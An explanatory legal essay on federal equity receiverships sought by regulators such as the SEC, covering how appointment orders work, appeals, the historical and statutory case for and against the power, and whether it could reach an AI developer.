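# Federal equity receivership over non-bank companies and its possible use on an AI developer

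## How a court puts a company into receivership at a regulator's request

In a federal equity receivership, a federal judge appoints an outsider, called a receiver, to control a company or its property under court supervision during a lawsuit. The receiver takes over from the managers, secures the money and records, runs the business or closes it, and usually ends by selling what is left and paying the proceeds to the people who lost money. "Equity" here is the old name for remedies, other than money damages, that English chancery courts developed and American federal courts adopted; it does not refer to shares.

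The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American securities markets, asks for receivers mostly in investment-fraud cases. According to the National Law Review's *A Practical Guide to Federal Equity Receiverships* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also use them. Secured lenders and feuding shareholders ask for them too. None of these parties needs a banking law to request a receiver, so the remedy is relevant to companies outside any special rescue scheme, including AI developers, the companies that train advanced AI models.

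The SEC's investor bulletin *10 Things to Know About Receivers* defines a receiver as a "neutral third-party custodian" who is an officer of the court, not an SEC employee, and who answers to the judge. This is accurate but incomplete, because the SEC plays a large part in choosing the receiver and writing the job description. *Judges' Corner*, from the receivers' professional association NAFER, adds that a receiver frees the parties to concentrate on the lawsuit. Receivers have an interest in making that argument, but it is a fair one.

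### Bankruptcy, monitors and failed banks

Receivership is most similar to bankruptcy, but bankruptcy follows a detailed federal code, specialist judges hear the cases, and filing stops most creditors from suing. Receivership has no such code. The receiver's powers come from the judge's appointment order, which the National Law Review guide likens to an operating manual. This flexibility makes a receivership quick to start and easy to fit to the case, but a receiver may be unable to take back payments that favored creditors received shortly before the collapse, or to get out of contracts that still bind the company. Courts don't have to apply bankruptcy rules where a receiver lacks these powers. In 2001, a group of investors asked the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California to make an SEC receiver administer an alleged Ponzi scheme (a fraud that pays earlier investors with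 later investors' money) the way a trustee would administer a bankruptcy estate, and the judge refused.

A monitor is much less intrusive than a receiver, because a monitor watches the managers and reports on them while they keep their jobs. An asset freeze is also less intrusive, since it forbids the defendant to move or spend specified property but leaves the defendant in possession of it.

A company enters equity receivership only if a judge agrees to it. By contrast, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks, can put a failing one into receivership under a banking statute without first getting a judge's approval. Failed brokerages also have their own statute, which provides for a trustee instead of a receiver. Lawyers dispute where a judge's power to order an equity receivership comes from and what a regulator must prove before the judge may use it,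 but the steps are well settled.

### From the complaint to the appointment

A regulator that wants a receiver appointed has to file a complaint alleging that the company broke some law, and then ask for the receiver as ancillary relief, meaning a remedy that supports the main order it wants. It cannot sue for a receivership alone because, as the lawyer Jared Perez writes in the National Law Review guide, "Receivership is not a cause of action in itself."

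Regulators often ask for a receiver when they file suit. In July 2020 the SEC sued Par Funding, a lender to small businesses legally named Complete Business Solutions Group. It alleged that the two people who controlled the company, Lisa McElhone and Joseph LaForte, had raised money through unregistered securities offerings and used it to make opportunistic loans. The SEC moved for a receiver at the same time, nobody opposed the motion, and the trial judge appointed a lawyer, Ryan Stumphauzer, as receiver that month, according to Judge Newsom in the appeals court decision *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Complete Business Solutions Group, Inc.* (2022).

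If the agency fears that the defendant would move money out of reach once warned, it can ask the judge to act before the defendant learns of the case. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge issue a temporary restraining order without notice if waiting would cause irreparable harm. The order expires after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it or the defendant consents to an extension. Practitioners call the day the asset freeze takes effect "takedown day" (*The Nuts and Bolts of a Federal Equity Receivership*, National Law Review, 2025).

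A court can also freeze a company's assets before it appoints a receiver. On May 13, 2022, the SEC sued StraightPath Venture Partners, which sold investors stakes in private companies before their expected stock-market listings, according to the agency's litigation release (2022). The SEC first got an order freezing assets and forbidding the destruction of documents, with a hearing on the receiver set for May 26, as the SEC (2022) announced at the time. The defendants filed a brief in opposition, then negotiated. On June 14, Judge Lewis Kaplan signed the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Consent Order Appointing Receiver* (2022), in which the defendants agreed to the appointment but kept their right to contest every allegation and to ask later for the receiver's removal. Control of the company changed a month after the complaint, even though the SEC had treated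 the case as an emergency.

The judge formally picks the receiver. *Oversight of Receivers and Distribution Agents* (2007), a review by the SEC's inspector general, found that judges could choose anyone qualified but usually appointed the person the enforcement staff recommended. It also found that an SEC lawyer typically drafted the appointment order, which the judge could then change. Some judges look for candidates themselves. In 2018 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi advertised on its website for candidates in an SEC case and posted an application form.

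Orders from different courts look alike because of the agency's role in drafting them. The paragraph on general powers in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Platinum Management (NY) LLC* (2017) recurs almost word for word in the Par Funding order of 2020 and the StraightPath order of 2022. The pool of receivers is also small. Melanie Cyganowski, for example, served in both Platinum and StraightPath.

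### Ten days to file copies elsewhere

Each federal trial court covers one of 94 districts, but a company's property is rarely all in one district. Under section 754 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, the receiver must file copies of the complaint and the appointment order in the federal court of every district where the company has property. The receiver has ten days to do this after the judge enters the order. Failure to file in a district ends the receiver's jurisdiction and control over the property there. A receiver who has filed can sue in any of these districts without a second appointment. Section 1692 lets the appointing court's legal process be carried out in each of them as if all the property were in one district.

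Receivers file in many districts because ten days is little time to locate a company's assets when its books are unreliable. In StraightPath, for instance, a copy of the New York court's *Consent Order Appointing Receiver* was filed in federal court in Nebraska. A missed deadline can usually be fixed. In Stanford Financial, a much larger fraud, the receiver found assets in districts where nobody had filed in time, so the court entered the appointment order again, which starts a new ten-day period.

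Federal law contains few other written rules on receiverships. Rule 66 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is three sentences long. It applies the ordinary rules to lawsuits in which someone seeks a receiver or a receiver sues, requires administration of the estate to accord with "the historical practice in federal courts or with a local rule", and forbids dismissal of the case without a court order. Section 959 of title 28 covers lawsuits that arise while a receiver is running a business and, as the trade publication DailyDAC explains, requires receivers to manage property in accordance with state law. Nearly everything else is set out in the order appointing the receiver.

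### What the Par Funding order gave the receiver

Judge Rodolfo Ruiz of the federal court in South Florida signed an expanded version of the Par Funding order, covering 19 entities, on August 13, 2020. It is a useful example because the main entity was a working lender with borrowers, staff and offices. The full text is public in *In re* (2020), from the Philadelphia Court of Common Pleas, because the judges there attached it when they put their own cases involving the companies on hold.

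**Management.** The order gave Stumphauzer every power that the officers, directors, managers and partners had held. Paragraph 5 dismissed the directors, officers, managers, employees, accountants and attorneys, who kept no authority unless the receiver chose to restore it. This clause separates a receiver from a monitor. The order also let him hire professionals "in his discretion", though a later paragraph limits that discretion by requiring a court order before he engages anyone to assist him.

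**Premises, accounts and records.** The receiver could immediately take possession of all property, including computers, hard drives and electronically stored information. He could also change the locks and open and redirect the mail. Only law enforcement could enter the premises without his written permission. U.S. Marshals in any district had to help him if he asked. Banks had to hold the accounts and could not take money from them to cover what the companies owed. Utilities had to keep the power and telephones on as long as he paid.

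**Questions and subpoenas.** Past and present officers, employees, lawyers, shareholders and creditors had to answer the receiver's questions under oath. He could issue subpoenas without waiting for the conference between the parties that must normally precede discovery in a federal lawsuit.

**Lawsuits.** The judge stayed all civil proceedings against the companies, their property, the receiver, and the former managers for what they did as managers. The stay covered arbitrations, foreclosures and bankruptcy cases, but not police or regulatory actions, so other agencies could still act. During the stay, the time limits on the companies' own claims against outsiders stopped running. The receiver could bring those claims with the court's permission, and the judge ordered him to consult SEC lawyers about litigation to recover property.

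The receiver could "manage, maintain, and/or wind-down business operations", and the initial choice among these was his. He needed a further court order to sell real estate, but he could sell everything else in the ordinary course of business, on terms he judged best, without one. Selling an entire business is hardly ordinary course, so a prudent receiver would ask the court anyway. The StraightPath judge was stricter and barred the receiver from making any payment or transfer above $10,000 without a court order.

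**Legal privilege.** Paragraph 44 gave the receiver the companies' attorney-client privilege, the right to keep exchanges with their lawyers confidential, and the power to waive it. He could therefore read what the old managers had asked the companies' lawyers and pass it to the SEC. The StraightPath defendants negotiated terms under which the receiver could not waive privilege over anything from before the appointment, or even read the material, unless the judge gave permission after hearing their objections. For a company with much sensitive legal advice on file, this may be the most important clause to contest.

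Only the receiver could put the companies into bankruptcy, and only with the judge's authorization. A bankruptcy trustee makes a receiver superfluous, according to Law360's *Choosing Between An SEC Receivership And Bankruptcy*, so ousted managers could otherwise get rid of him by filing a petition.

The receiver posted no bond and was liable only if the appointing judge found bad faith, malfeasance, gross negligence or reckless disregard of his duties.

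The order also sets a timetable, to which section 754 adds one entry:

| Deadline | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 business days after notice | Banks and others holding assets | Certify the balance or describe the asset |
| 10 days after the order | The companies | Swear to a list of property, staff and creditors |
| 10 days after the order | The receiver | File copies in other districts (section 754) |
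| 30 days after the order | The companies | Account for all property and transfers since January 1, 2015, and every expense over $1,000 |
| 30 days after each quarter | The receiver | Report on cash, property, claims and creditors, and say whether to continue |
| 45 days after each quarter | The receiver | Apply for fees, having shown the SEC the bill 30 days before |

The duties on "the companies" in that table are slightly odd, since the same order dismissed everyone who could sign for them. The StraightPath order is better drafted on this point because it required three named individuals to give a sworn statement within 14 days, subject to their constitutional right to stay silent.

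If the old managers hide records or refuse to leave, the receiver files a motion for contempt. The practitioner article in the National Law Review advises including the power to seize property and change locks in the initial order, so that nobody disputes it when the receiver arrives.

### Claims, distribution and discharge

After establishing what the company has, the receiver sells assets by auction, by private sale or, for small items, on eBay. The receiver also sues people who received company money without giving fair value. Investors and creditors file claims by a deadline, and late claims typically fail. The receiver then proposes a plan for dividing the money, and the judge must find the plan fair and reasonable. Courts often favor paying investors in proportion to their net losses, according to the SEC bulletin, but they can choose another formula. The defendant gets whatever remains,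 which is usually nothing, according to Law360.

This takes years. The SEC sued Legend Venture Partners, another seller of pre-listing shares, in 2023. The judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York set the claims procedure and deadlines in May 2025 (*Order Granting Motion to Establish Procedures for Resolution of Interests and Claims*, 2025) and approved the distribution plan that August. The receiver, Cyganowski, reported a mid-November sale to the court in *Receiver's Report of Sale of Certain Pre-IPO Shares*. At the end, the receiver files a final accounting and a last fee application, and the judge discharges the receiver and closes the estate.

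Appointment orders did not always require a final accounting. In 2007 the SEC's inspector general sampled seven orders, some of them for agents who only distribute money, and found that five required activity reports and two required a final accounting. The review recommended writing such duties into the orders, and the Par Funding order contains both.

### Who pays

The receiver is paid from the receivership estate, which leaves less money for the victims to share. Each quarter the receiver files an itemized fee application, the SEC and other interested parties can object, and the judge decides. Under the Par Funding order, the court could hold back 20% of each bill until the end of the receivership, when the receiver has to set out the costs and benefits of all the litigation. In StraightPath, the parties agreed that no more than $1.15 million of a fund held in escrow could be spent on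 running the receivership.

Enforcement staff told the inspector general in 2007 that receivers generally charged reasonable fees but sometimes over-billed, claimed unreasonably high expenses or pursued assets they had little chance of recovering. Fees also continue for as long as the case lasts. The New York court's *Order Approving Eleventh Interim Application of Stretto, Inc.* covers the work of the StraightPath receiver's claims agent for the last three months of 2024, two and a half years after the receiver was appointed.

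### Who can appeal at once

Federal appeals courts normally wait for a final judgment, which in a receivership could come years after the managers lost the company. Congress made an exception in section 1292(a)(2) of title 28 of the U.S. Code (*Interlocutory decisions*). It allows an immediate appeal from orders "appointing receivers, or refusing orders to wind up receiverships", or refusing to take steps toward winding up, such as directing a sale. An appeal does not by itself suspend the receivership, so the receiver stays in charge unless a court orders otherwise. The law firm McDonald Hopkins notes in *Timing and finality requirements for appealing federal court receivership orders* that the defendant has 30 or 60 days to file. The longer period applies when a federal agency is a party.

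Courts read the exception narrowly. In October 2020 the Par Funding receiver persuaded the trial judge to add a family trust and McElhone's personal real estate to the estate, on the ground that investors' money had flowed into them. The defendants appealed, arguing that this amounted to a new appointment over new property. Judge Newsom dismissed the appeal in August 2022. He read the statute as covering only "front-end" orders that create a receivership and "back-end" orders that refuse to end one. He saw no reason why Congress would bar an appeal over a $100 million brokerage account and allow one over a trivial company. His reasoning is sound, but it leaves a company added to an existing receivership with no immediate appeal under this provision, even though it loses its management just as completely as the first company did.

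The newest ruling on appeals during a receivership is the Fifth Circuit's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Timothy Barton* (June 3, 2026). The SEC accuses Barton, a Texas defendant, of defrauding more than 100 investors. He had filed about thirteen appeals in three years, and in an early one the court threw out the first order appointing a receiver over his companies. This time he challenged an order that lifted the litigation stay so that a bankruptcy court could dismiss ten of his companies' cases. He argued that he could appeal because the stay was an injunction. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, following the Sixth. It acknowledged that the Third and Ninth Circuits have accepted appeals against litigation stays on that theory, so the answer depends on where the case is. In the Fifth Circuit, parties can still appeal orders about sales and distributions before the case ends, under a separate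 judge-made doctrine. The judges also told Barton to explain why they should not sanction him, repeating an earlier warning that his appeals had "significantly reduced funds potentially available" to the people the receivership is meant to repay.

### How common it is

The SEC filed 348 enforcement actions in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2026 (SEC, 2026). Of these, 235 were standalone cases, and the other 113 were follow-on proceedings to bar or suspend people from the industry. The agency obtained orders for $1.095 billion, including $752 million in forfeited profits and interest and $343 million in penalties. It returned about $731 million to more than 250,000 investors. These totals cover every kind of case, from insider trading to misleading disclosures, so they don't show how many companies are in receivership.

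A better but older indication is the list on the SEC's *Receiverships* (2017) web page, which had about 95 entries when it was archived in December 2020. Some cases appear twice, the SEC warns that the list may be incomplete, and some of the receiverships listed may already have closed. Most of the names belong to investment funds, lenders and similar ventures, but a few are operating companies, such as World Class Limousines. On the same page, the SEC invites people to apply to work as receivers, whose jobs can include taking control of assets, distributing them, and operating businesses.

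## The case that courts already have this power

The SEC, the Solicitor General (who argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court) and most federal appeals courts hold that a judge can appoint a receiver even if no statute mentions receivers. In their view, Congress gave the federal courts this power when it let them hear suits in equity, because equity courts already appointed receivers. A 2002 securities statute gave the SEC a second, written basis for requesting a receiver.

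### Chancery and the railroads

England's Court of Chancery was appointing receivers by the reign of Elizabeth I, according to a 1918 treatise by Ralph Clark. Solicitor General D. John Sauer quotes the treatise in the SEC's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition*, filed in Timothy Barton's case in February 2026. Early receivers mostly collected rents and looked after property while rival claimants fought in court. Clark explains that courts appointed them because a judgment about property is futile if the property is gone by the time the judge rules.

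Chancery also helped creditors collect from insolvent debtors. Kroeger's *The Jurisdiction of Courts of Equity to Administer Insolvents' Estates*, an article the Supreme Court cited in 1935, covers two early kinds of creditors' suit. Creditors used one to seek a dead debtor's assets held by the executor, and the other to seek a living debtor's assets that only a court of equity could reach.

American judges first used receivers to run large companies in the nineteenth century, when railroads defaulted. A railroad was worth little in pieces, towns depended on its trains, and Congress did not create a bankruptcy procedure for railroads until 1933. A federal judge would therefore appoint a receiver who kept the trains running, paid the staff and, with the judge's permission, borrowed money that would be repaid before the existing bonds. The Supreme Court approved such borrowing in *Wallace v.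 Loomis* (1877). After the Panic of 1893, the Union Pacific, the Northern Pacific and the Santa Fe were all in receivership at the same time, and they stayed there for years.

Small lines went into receivership too. In an 1890s case reported in volume 90 of the Federal Reporter, the plaintiffs asked for a receiver to "manage and operate" a street railway in Asheville under the court's directions. By the 1920s, judges were also appointing receivers for ordinary manufacturers, including an Illinois woolen cloth maker with 1,500 stockholders.

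The railroad cases are good evidence that a court can keep a very large company operating through a receiver, but they are weaker evidence for the way the SEC uses receivers. Courts usually appointed railroad receivers at the request of creditors or the company itself, and often chose the company's own executives (the Santa Fe's president was one of its first receivers). An SEC receiver is appointed at the government's request and removes the executives.

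### *Gordon v. Washington*

Sauer's main authority on the purpose of a receivership is *Gordon v. Washington* (1935), in which Justice Harlan Fiske Stone wrote that a receivership is "only a means to reach some legitimate end" sought in a court of equity. Sauer quotes the sentence without the word "only" and leaves out the one after it: "It is not an end in itself." He also doesn't mention that the Court reversed the appointment.

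Pennsylvania's secretary of banking had taken over a troubled trust company, along with two pools of mortgages together worth more than $4.6 million. Two investors from other states sued in federal court for receivers over the pools. They asked for nothing else of substance and didn't accuse the secretary of misconduct. The trial judge gave the secretary an hour and a half's notice by telephone, held a hearing and appointed the receivers. Stone called this an abuse of discretion. He wrote that English judges had refused from the beginning to appoint a receiver over property that nobody was asking them to dispose of. He also wrote that a plaintiff must make "a plain showing of some threatened loss or injury to the property".

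*Gordon* still helps the government more than its outcome suggests. Before reversing, Stone held that the trial court had jurisdiction and that the investors had asked for something a court of equity "is competent to give". He reversed because the trial judge had misused that power. The Judiciary Act of 1789 had given the lower federal courts jurisdiction over all suits in equity, which Stone took to mean suits decided on English chancery principles "as they have been developed in the federal courts". That last phrase matters to the SEC because the railroad receiverships came long after 1789.

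The SEC, by contrast, usually asks for the return of investors' money as well, so the receiver has property to protect until the judge decides who gets it. *Gordon* applies less directly if the SEC seeks only an injunction against future violations, because Stone was writing about a final order "involving the disposition of property".

### The tobacco trust

In *United States v. American Tobacco* (1911), the Supreme Court found that the companies controlling most of the American tobacco trade had violated the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute. The Act charges courts with preventing and restraining violations but does not mention receivers. The Court nevertheless said it could immediately order either of two general remedies. One was an injunction barring the whole combination from interstate commerce. The other was a receiver, who would take charge of all the combination's property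 in the United States, stop the violation from continuing, and sell the property or otherwise arrange it lawfully.

The justices ordered neither an injunction nor a receivership. An injunction might have stopped the supply of tobacco and raised prices. The "extensive power" of an immediate receivership might have done "grievous injury to the public" and caused heavy losses to innocent people, such as investors who knew nothing of the wrongdoing. The justices gave the lower court six months, with up to sixty more days if necessary, to settle on a plan for breaking up the combination. If there was no plan by then, it would be "the duty of the court" to enforce the statute, either by an injunction or "by the appointment of a receiver".

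So the lower court would have had to act, but it could have chosen the injunction. It approved a break-up plan that November, and no receiver ever took over.

This is arguably the best precedent for a broad power, although Sauer does not cite it in *Barton*. The receiver would have taken over a profitable, solvent business to stop it from breaking the law, with no stolen money to guard. But the justices had already found the combination illegal, whereas the SEC usually asks for a receiver at the start of a case. And since nobody was appointed, no court had to decide what such a receiver could do.

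### How the SEC came to use receivers

When Congress created the SEC in the 1930s, it let the agency ask courts only for injunctions against future violations, as Justice Neil Gorsuch recounted in the Supreme Court's *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). Neither the Securities Act of 1933 nor the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 provides for receivers, although some later statutes do. The SEC asked courts to appoint receivers anyway, as ancillary relief, on the theory that a court that can issue an injunction can also grant whatever else is needed to make it effective.

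In *Lankenau v. Coggeshall & Hicks* (1965), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, acknowledged that the 1934 Act does not explicitly provide for appointing receivers but saw "little reason to doubt that equitable power to do so exists." The SEC and later judges repeated that sentence. The Second Circuit was less sure how far a receiver's powers extended. The Ninth Circuit had held in 1960 that under the 1933 Act the power to liquidate a company was almost nonexistent.

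A year later the Second Circuit upheld the appointment of a receiver for S & P National, a holding company with about 600 stockholders, and two subsidiaries. The SEC's case was about registration and reporting. The companies had operated for years as unregistered investment companies, had filed no annual reports for three years, and appeared to have filed false reports about who controlled them. They had held no stockholders' meeting for eleven years, then called one for the morning of the court hearing. Judge Wilfred Feinberg thought the violations and the lack of real management were enough to justify a receiver. He added that courts should not appoint receivers "as a matter of course" when the SEC requests them, and that he might have ruled differently if the only aim had been a quick liquidation.

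By 1972 the SEC was more confident. In a case against the brokerage Alan Hughes Inc., the judge first declined to appoint a receiver and instead sent a "special fiscal agent" to examine the books. The judge appointed a receiver after the agent reported chaotic records and the apparent diversion of more than $100,000 of a customer's cash to Hughes's private use. Hughes appealed, and the SEC told the Second Circuit in its brief that the authority to appoint a receiver "is not open to serious dispute". It relied on *Lankenau*, *S & P National* and two Supreme Court decisions, *Borak* (1964) and *Mills* (1970), that let shareholders sue over misleading proxy statements. In *Mills* the justices had said they could not infer from the 1934 Act a purpose to limit the courts' power to grant appropriate remedies.

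The reasoning in this line of cases is thin. *Lankenau* relied on a securities treatise, Feinberg relied on *Lankenau*, and the SEC relied on both. *Borak* and *Mills* come from a period when the Supreme Court read remedies into statutes much more freely than it does now. Still, appeals courts have agreed for sixty years and Congress has never objected, so a trial judge has little reason to reconsider the question from scratch.

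### *Wencke* and people outside the lawsuit

Judge Anthony Kennedy wrote the fullest early opinion, *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Wencke* (1980), for the Ninth Circuit before he joined the Supreme Court. Walter Wencke had gained control of a company called Sun Fruit by fraud and moved most of its assets to his other companies. In 1975 he persuaded a Nevada state court to put Sun Fruit into receivership and appoint him as receiver, which helped him hide the looting.

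Sun Fruit held the lease on a California motel. The lease treated the appointment of a receiver as a breach, so the landlord, Superior Motels, sued in state court to get the motel back and won a default judgment. Before Superior could take possession, a federal judge in the SEC's case appointed a new receiver and ordered everyone, including people outside the lawsuit, to stop proceedings against Wencke's companies. Nobody had found that Superior was linked to the fraud. Superior argued that a court could not bind it in a case it was not a party to.

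Kennedy wrote that the power to appoint a receiver "does not in the first instance depend on a statutory grant of power" but derives from "the inherent power of a court of equity to fashion effective relief." Judges and lawyers often quote this passage, but it carries a little less weight than they give it because Superior had not challenged the receivership itself. Kennedy also had support in decisions from the Second, Fourth, Seventh and Eighth Circuits and from his own.

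The contested question was how far the stay could reach. An ordinary injunction binds the parties, their agents and people acting in concert with them. Kennedy held that a receivership stay can reach further because the court has taken control of property and can protect it against anyone who knows of the order. He compared this to bankruptcy, where a stay on creditors is routine. He thought a stay could also prevent collusive lawsuits that would continue the fraud, and give the receiver time to understand the books.

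Kennedy required that outsiders be able to ask the judge for permission to proceed, and that the judge then weigh the receiver's need for time against the harm to the outsider and the strength of the outsider's claim. The need for time counts for less as the receivership goes on. Superior said the receiver was collecting about $20,000 a month more from the motel than he needed for the $10,000 rent. Kennedy upheld the original refusal to let Superior proceed. But because more than two years had passed, he sent the case back for the judge to decide whether the stay was still justified and whether a bond should protect Superior.

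Other appeals courts adopted the rule. The Tenth Circuit (2010) rejected a secured creditor's argument that a judge had exceeded his equitable powers by staying foreclosure on property in Nevada. The Fifth Circuit, citing *Wencke*, calls the power to issue such stays "axiomatic" and extends it to private arbitration. In *USSEC v. Chicago Title Company* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected a challenge to a trial court's authority to permanently end, rather than just pause, outsiders' state-court cases.

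### The 2002 statute and *Liu*

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under one of its provisions, now 15 U.S.C. § 78u(d)(5), the SEC may seek, and a federal court may grant, "any equitable relief that may be appropriate or necessary for ..." in any case the agency brings under the securities laws.

The clause does not define equitable relief. The Supreme Court considered what the term covers in *Liu v. SEC* (2020), a case against a couple who had raised about $27 million from Chinese investors for a California cancer center they never built. The SEC wanted all the money back, a remedy known as disgorgement. The justices asked whether disgorgement is among the kinds of relief "typically available in equity". They ruled 8–1 that it is, but only up to the wrongdoer's net profits and only if the money is awarded for victims.

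Receivers should pass this test more easily than disgorgement did, because they have gone by the same name for more than four hundred years, while courts stripped wrongdoers of their profits under several names and with varying rules. Under *Liu*, however, a remedy that qualifies also keeps its traditional limits, and in that case the limits ended the SEC's practice of keeping the money for the Treasury. For receivers, the old limits would presumably include Stone's requirements that the receiver serve some further order and that the property be in danger.

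*Sripetch*, decided on June 4, 2026, used the same method. The justices unanimously held that the SEC can obtain disgorgement without proving that investors lost money, because equity courts had never required a loss. They left open whether the SEC can obtain it for violations that do not invade investors' legally protected interests. Gorsuch also noted that Congress had amended the statute six months after *Liu*. Congress added disgorgement by name, but it did not add receivers or change section 78u(d)(5).

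### The government's argument in *Barton*

Barton asked the Supreme Court to hear his case, arguing that the receivership over his companies had no sufficiently clear basis in statute. Sauer's first answer was procedural. Barton had appealed twice about the receivership without ever questioning the court's authority to order one, and the Supreme Court does not usually consider arguments that the lower courts never heard. Sauer then defended the authority on the merits, in roughly these steps:

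| Step | Rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. Chancery appointed receivers before the Constitution, and the federal courts inherited the power | History |
| 2. A court may use a receiver to reach a legitimate end, such as keeping property intact until judgment (*Gordon*, *Wallace*) | History, through precedent |
| 3. Congress regulates receivers in sections 754, 959 and 1292 of title 28, and Rule 66 refers to "historical practice" | Text that assumes the power exists |
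| 4. In the 1930s Congress let the courts hear the SEC's suits in equity, which gave the SEC access to all the traditional remedies | Text, with history to fill it in |
| 5. Section 78u(d)(5) allows any equitable relief for the benefit of investors | Text |
| 6. Under *Liu*, equitable relief means what equity courts typically granted, and they granted receiverships for centuries | History, to give step 5 its meaning |

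Quoting the Eleventh Circuit's Par Funding decision, Sauer concludes that trial courts have "both statutory and residual equitable authority" to appoint receivers in SEC cases. Residual authority is the power courts would have without the statute.

The first step is sound, but limited. Sauer cites *Grupo Mexicano* (1999), a Supreme Court case about asset freezes, for the rule that federal courts can grant the relief equity courts gave when the Constitution was ratified. But a chancery receiver who collected rents had a narrower role than a receiver who dismisses the board of a working company. Railroad receivers are a much closer precedent, but they appeared decades after ratification.

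The second step overstates *Wallace*. Sauer cites it to show that nobody can seriously dispute a court's power to appoint a receiver over "entities implicated in ongoing litigation". The justices in *Wallace* were discussing only receivers who manage a railroad that a court is holding for its secured creditors. In *Gordon*, Stone cited *Wallace* only for receivers over mortgaged property awaiting foreclosure.

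The provisions in the third step govern where a receiver files papers, who can sue him and which orders a party can appeal. Sauer writes that Congress "recognized and channeled" the authority through such statutes. That is a fair description, but a law about how to use a power does not create it. Some of these laws do show that Congress had operating businesses in mind. The forerunner of section 959, passed in 1887 at the height of the railroad receiverships, let people sue a receiver over how he ran the business without first getting permission from the court that had appointed him.

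For the fourth step, Sauer relies on the Fifth Circuit's decision in the Stanford Financial case and on *Deckert* (1940), which investors brought, not the SEC. The fifth step is the only one in which Congress expressly gives the SEC a broad right to equitable remedies, and under the sixth, history determines what those remedies are. The argument therefore depends on the claim that receiverships of this kind are a traditional equitable remedy. That claim is strong for receivers in general but weaker for a receiver who takes over a solvent company before trial and over its objection.

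Barton also argued that a statute as general as section 78u(d)(5) cannot authorize a remedy that tests constitutional limits unless Congress clearly says so. Sauer replied that Congress has made clear statements about receivers in provisions that courts have applied for decades. This reply is the least convincing part of the brief, because the clearest of those statements are in statutes about other kinds of companies.

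The Supreme Court showed some interest in *Timothy Barton v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025). According to the docket, the justices asked the SEC for a response after it had waived its right to give one. Outsiders filed ten briefs, including one from the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, and one from the Open-Source AI Foundation. The justices declined to hear the case on March 30, 2026 and refused to reconsider on May 26. Declining a case does not endorse the ruling below, so the Supreme Court has still not decided whether section 78u(d)(5) authorizes receivers. Barton conceded that the appeals courts do not disagree on that question.

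### Why the line of business doesn't matter

The government's argument doesn't depend on what the company does. Judges have used or approved receivers for railroads, a cloth maker, a motel lessee and a brokerage, and Barton's companies owned a hotel and apartment buildings. If the argument is right, an AI developer that the SEC sued for defrauding its investors could not avoid a receiver by arguing that it isn't a financial firm or that Congress has passed no special law for failing AI companies. *American Tobacco* suggests that being large and profitable would not protect it either.

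To obtain a receiver over an AI developer, a regulator would first have to sue over a violation of a law it enforces. The danger of the developer's products would not be enough on its own. Section 78u(d)(5) covers only the SEC, and only relief that benefits investors, who may be profiting from a company that endangers other people. Any other agency would need its own statute or have to rely solely on the courts' inherent power.

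A judge who has this power does not have to use it, as *Gordon* shows. A judge asked to take over a company whose AI models many businesses use every day would worry about harming the public, as the justices did in *American Tobacco*.

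## The case that the power is narrow or has no legal basis

Timothy Barton objected to the breadth of his SEC receivership. His petition, as SCOTUSblog's *Barton v. Securities and Exchange Commission* summarizes it, asked whether a general right to "equitable relief" lets a court seize every company that benefited "to the slightest degree" from an alleged fraud, and so leave the owner unable to defend himself in a criminal trial. In *Reply Brief for the Petitioner*, Barton (2026) told the justices that he did not deny the SEC's authority to seek receivers or the courts' authority to appoint them.

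Some of Barton's supporters went further. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a nonprofit law firm that challenges the powers of federal agencies, told the Court in November 2025 that no statute lets judges appoint receivers with such powers in ordinary SEC cases. In *Brief of Amici Curiae United States Congressional Representatives*, four Republican House members (Mace, Weber and colleagues, 2025) accepted that courts can order money returned to investors, but not that courts can take over and manage businesses. The Alliance's argument would make most modern SEC receiverships unlawful, while Barton's would keep receivers lawful but let them take over fewer companies.

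One lawyer, Paul Rossi, filed seven of the ten outside briefs, according to the Supreme Court docket in *Timothy Barton, Petitioner v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025), so Barton had less broad support than their number suggests. One of Rossi's clients, the Open-Source AI Foundation (2025), likened receiverships to closed-source AI because the public can inspect neither, but it did not discuss receivers for AI companies.

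### What equity courts traditionally did

In *Pusey & Jones Co. v. Hanssen* (1923), the Supreme Court overturned a receivership over a Delaware company. A Delaware statute let creditors with no collateral and no court judgment ask for a receiver over an insolvent company. Hanssen was such a creditor, and a federal judge granted his request. Justice Louis Brandeis reasoned that a receiver only preserves property until a court settles who has a right to it, and an ordinary creditor has no right to any of the debtor's property before winning a judgment. Delaware could not change this by statute, because a state cannot enlarge the remedies that federal equity courts give.

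Critics could say that the SEC is in a worse position than Hanssen, since the company doesn't owe it anything when the case begins.

Their second precedent is *Grupo Mexicano* (1999). A Mexican toll-road builder had stopped paying notes held by American investment funds and was handing its remaining assets to other creditors. The funds sued for their money, and the trial judge froze the assets. The Supreme Court reversed 5–4. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that federal courts have the equity powers the English Court of Chancery had in 1789, and that Chancery would not have frozen a debtor's assets for a creditor without a judgment. English judges began doing so only in 1975. Scalia thought Congress, not the courts, should decide whether to copy them.

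A receiver who dismisses the board intrudes much more than a freeze does. Mace and colleagues conclude that traditional equity had no remedy like a receivership that runs indefinitely and distributes money "at the agency's direction". Lummis (2025), in *Brief for U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis as Amicus Curiae*, adds that equity courts did not punish people, yet the first order against Barton's companies gave penalizing past conduct as one of its purposes. (The Fifth Circuit had already thrown out that order for other reasons.)

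The main reply is that both precedents involved creditors seeking only to collect a debt. Scalia distinguished *Deckert* (1940), in which defrauded buyers of securities asked a court to undo the sale and return their money. That claim was equitable, and the Court had let the trial judge protect the assets while the case was pending. The SEC usually asks for disgorgement, which the Court has also classed as equitable, so *Grupo Mexicano* does not affect most SEC receiverships. It would be a serious obstacle to a receivership meant only to preserve money for a civil penalty, because penalties are not an equitable remedy.

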